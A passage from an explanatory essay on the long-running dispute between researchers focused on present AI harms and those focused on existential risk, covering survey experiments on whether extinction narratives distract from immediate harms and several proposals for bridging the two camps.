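Krakovna's list did not include political attention, which may be scarcer than money. Conference time is limited, so a session on one subject leaves less time for others. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risks dealt with subjects connected to existential risk, and the fourth dealt with threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said they did not mean to minimise bias or misinformation, which they thought other international and national bodies could handle better. That was a sensible reason for an international meeting to concentrate on global risks, but the choice meant that heads of government spent most of their time on the subjects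 Crawford had complained about.

Laws and executive orders can cover both present harms and advanced AI, because they can simply be made longer. President Biden's order on AI, published a few days before the summit, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. Buolamwini called it quite comprehensive. In 2016, by contrast, most of the pressure had been to leave out long-term risk, and speakers at the White House workshops insisted on discussing only short-term issues.

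### What frightening headlines do to other worries

Krakovna agreed with the critics about the media. She wrote that most articles on advanced AI were alarmist pieces about the Terminator, and that this caricature led researchers to dismiss the risk. She would have been happy for journalists to stop writing about superintelligence and cover the safety and ethics of existing systems instead.

Coverage of one risk might still make readers worry less about another. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They assigned participants to read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that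 the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened. The table gives the average difference between people who read about existential risk and the control group.

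| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | not measured | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk. The rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up by one point and the rest not changing. If the distraction argument were right about readers, the figures in the other three rows should be negative. Only one is, the fall of 0.42 in the second study.

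Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so they corrected for this. After the correction, only the two figures for existential harm and the +0.18 for immediate harm were statistically significant. The fall of 0.42 was just short of significance, with an adjusted p-value of 5.1 percent, and it did not recur in the larger third study. The third study may have missed a real effect, but chance is a more likely explanation.

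People in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though existential harm could mean the end of humanity, so perhaps they did not take the existential scenarios very literally.

The title of the study is a little stronger than its evidence. Participants read five headlines once and answered questions straight afterwards, which is very different from reading such stories for years. Hoes and Gilardi recruited them through a website for paid survey-takers and balanced the samples by gender and ideology, so the participants were not a random sample of the public. They could also give both kinds of risk a 9 in the ratings shown in the table, whereas an editor has to choose between them for a given spot on the front page. Hoes is more careful in a quote published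 by the University of Zurich, saying the result shows that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

The experiments also did not measure effects on funding or careers. A foundation could move its money, or a student could choose a different thesis, without any change in the public's worries. The participants answered in 2024, when ChatGPT had made AI familiar, so they may have had firmer opinions than newspaper readers did in 2016.

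### Three attempts to end the dispute

A few months after Crawford's article appeared, Seth Baum (2016) replied in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that people did not have to choose between the two concerns, because some measures would help with both. A military drone built to kill terrorists might also kill civilians, and a superintelligence built to trade shares might attack people. In both cases a machine causes harm as a side effect of pursuing another goal, so research on side effects could help prevent both.

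Baum's 2018 paper named the two sides. "Presentists" want attention to go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists" want it to go to AI that might transform the world. Baum thought the division between "societalists" and "intellectualists" mattered more. Societalists want AI to benefit society, whether they focus on near-term or long-term effects, while intellectualists develop it for its own sake. He also rewrote Crawford's paragraph so that it described researchers' pride in their technical achievements, rather than fear of superintelligence, as the distraction.

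Baum expected futurists to gain from promoting near-term concerns because researchers and officials were already interested in them, and researchers who got used to thinking about society might keep doing so as AI advanced. The argument is plausible if the main obstacle is researchers who don't care about either kind of harm. It is less helpful to a foundation choosing between two good applications for one grant, because Baum left disagreements about which harms to prioritize to ordinary ethical and political debate.

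In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that policies and collaborations formed around present problems could affect what happens much later, so people worried about the long term should help to shape them. They also argued that people working on present problems could learn from long-term researchers' forecasting and planning for unlikely events.

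In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" caused part of the disagreement. They cited a 2016 exchange in which Oren Etzioni used a survey to argue that experts did not expect superintelligence soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on its coming soon. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's view, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important it was to work on the problem already, and whether such work could achieve anything.

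"Beyond Near- and Long-Term", a 2020 paper by Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, proposed replacing the labels "near-term" and "long-term" with four dimensions, each a matter of degree. One question they thought researchers had neglected was whether injustices caused by current algorithms could make inequality permanent.

| Dimension | What it describes | Where this question falls |
|---|---|---|
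| Capabilities | How advanced the AI system is | Systems already in use |
| Impacts | How far into the future the effects reach | Generations ahead |
| Certainty | How well people understand the problem | Mixed, since researchers have documented bias but can only guess whether its effects would be permanent |
| Extremity | How large the effects might be | Potentially very large |

The question is near-term by the first dimension and long-term by the second, so either camp might leave it to the other. If each of the four dimensions had only two settings, there would be 16 combinations, and the usual labels describe two of them. Prunkl and Whittlestone said most of their own research fell in this neglected area, on the later effects of fairly ordinary systems. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* makes a similar case for studying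 the next 5 to 15 years. It argues that work on present harms tends to start only after something has gone wrong, while work on human-level AI is often too abstract to guide decisions today.

### What the peacemakers' critics replied

One reader who was mainly concerned about the far future doubted Prunkl and Whittlestone's example. People with that outlook use "long-lasting" to mean at least centuries and perhaps millions of years, and the reader could not see how today's algorithms would keep inequality in place for that long. If Prunkl and Whittlestone meant only decades, their question was still a good one, but it did not concern the kind of permanent loss that had led people to study advanced AI. Separating the dimensions had at least made this disagreement easier to see.

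Critics on the other side objected to building bridges at all. Bender titled a 2023 essay "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical", and others denied that both sides had value. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, which supports bridging, argues that such critics are a minority and that many people would cooperate in return for some concessions. Some ethics researchers wanted people concerned about advanced AI to admit that talk of extinction helps technology companies, whether or not the danger is real.

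*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* also identifies what is probably the main disagreement, which is how likely people are to lose control of an AI system. Almost anyone would agree that preventing this deserves a great deal of money if the chance is 10 percent within a few decades, but if the chance is practically zero, any money spent on it is wasted, whatever budget it came from. People who agreed on the size of the risk would have little reason to argue about whether it is a distraction, but neither new terminology nor a more civil debate can settle how large it is.

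### The dispute in 2026

The argument has continued. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) compares the two sides to a snake eating its own tail, because the same disagreements about values and evidence recur at conferences, on social media and in public bets between researchers. Roytburg and Miller list two main obstacles to cooperation. One is the distraction argument, and the other, from the opposite side, is doubt that anyone could put the ethics community's recommendations into practice.

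The positions have moved closer in some places. AlgorithmWatch, which works on present harms, takes long-term risks seriously in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It objects mainly to the outsized attention that superintelligence receives while existing models already need governing. FLI, a group concerned with advanced AI, announced in March 2026 that it would work with Florida's state agencies to protect families from dangerous AI companion apps, including by training crisis counsellors.

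Emphasising present harms may also be a good tactic. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not led to lasting public action. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found support for their view that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Trippenbach works for a foundation that tries to involve the public in AI policy, so the study is partly advice to campaigners. But it fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that immediate harms worry people more. If both are right, extinction never competed very strongly with present harms for the public's concern.

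Research on AI ethics and AI safety is still largely separate. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the problems that the two fields study and looks for ones they could share. Environmental inequality and the management of workers by algorithm appear almost only in ethics papers, while most work on the inner mechanisms of models appears only in safety papers.

*Whose Safety?*, by Silva and Oduro, repeats Crawford's complaint with new evidence. None of the safety papers they examined names Black communities, and 37 percent of the abstracts describe no harm to anyone. The others mostly define harm by what a model does, such as producing a forbidden answer, rather than by who gets hurt. They fear this narrow view will become the default for testing AI in general as safety research overtakes ethics research.

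The competition has changed since 2016, though. Hardly any of those papers are about catastrophic risks. If safety research is now crowding out work on discrimination, it is mostly through studies of how chatbots work and how people bypass their safeguards, rather than through speculation about superintelligence.
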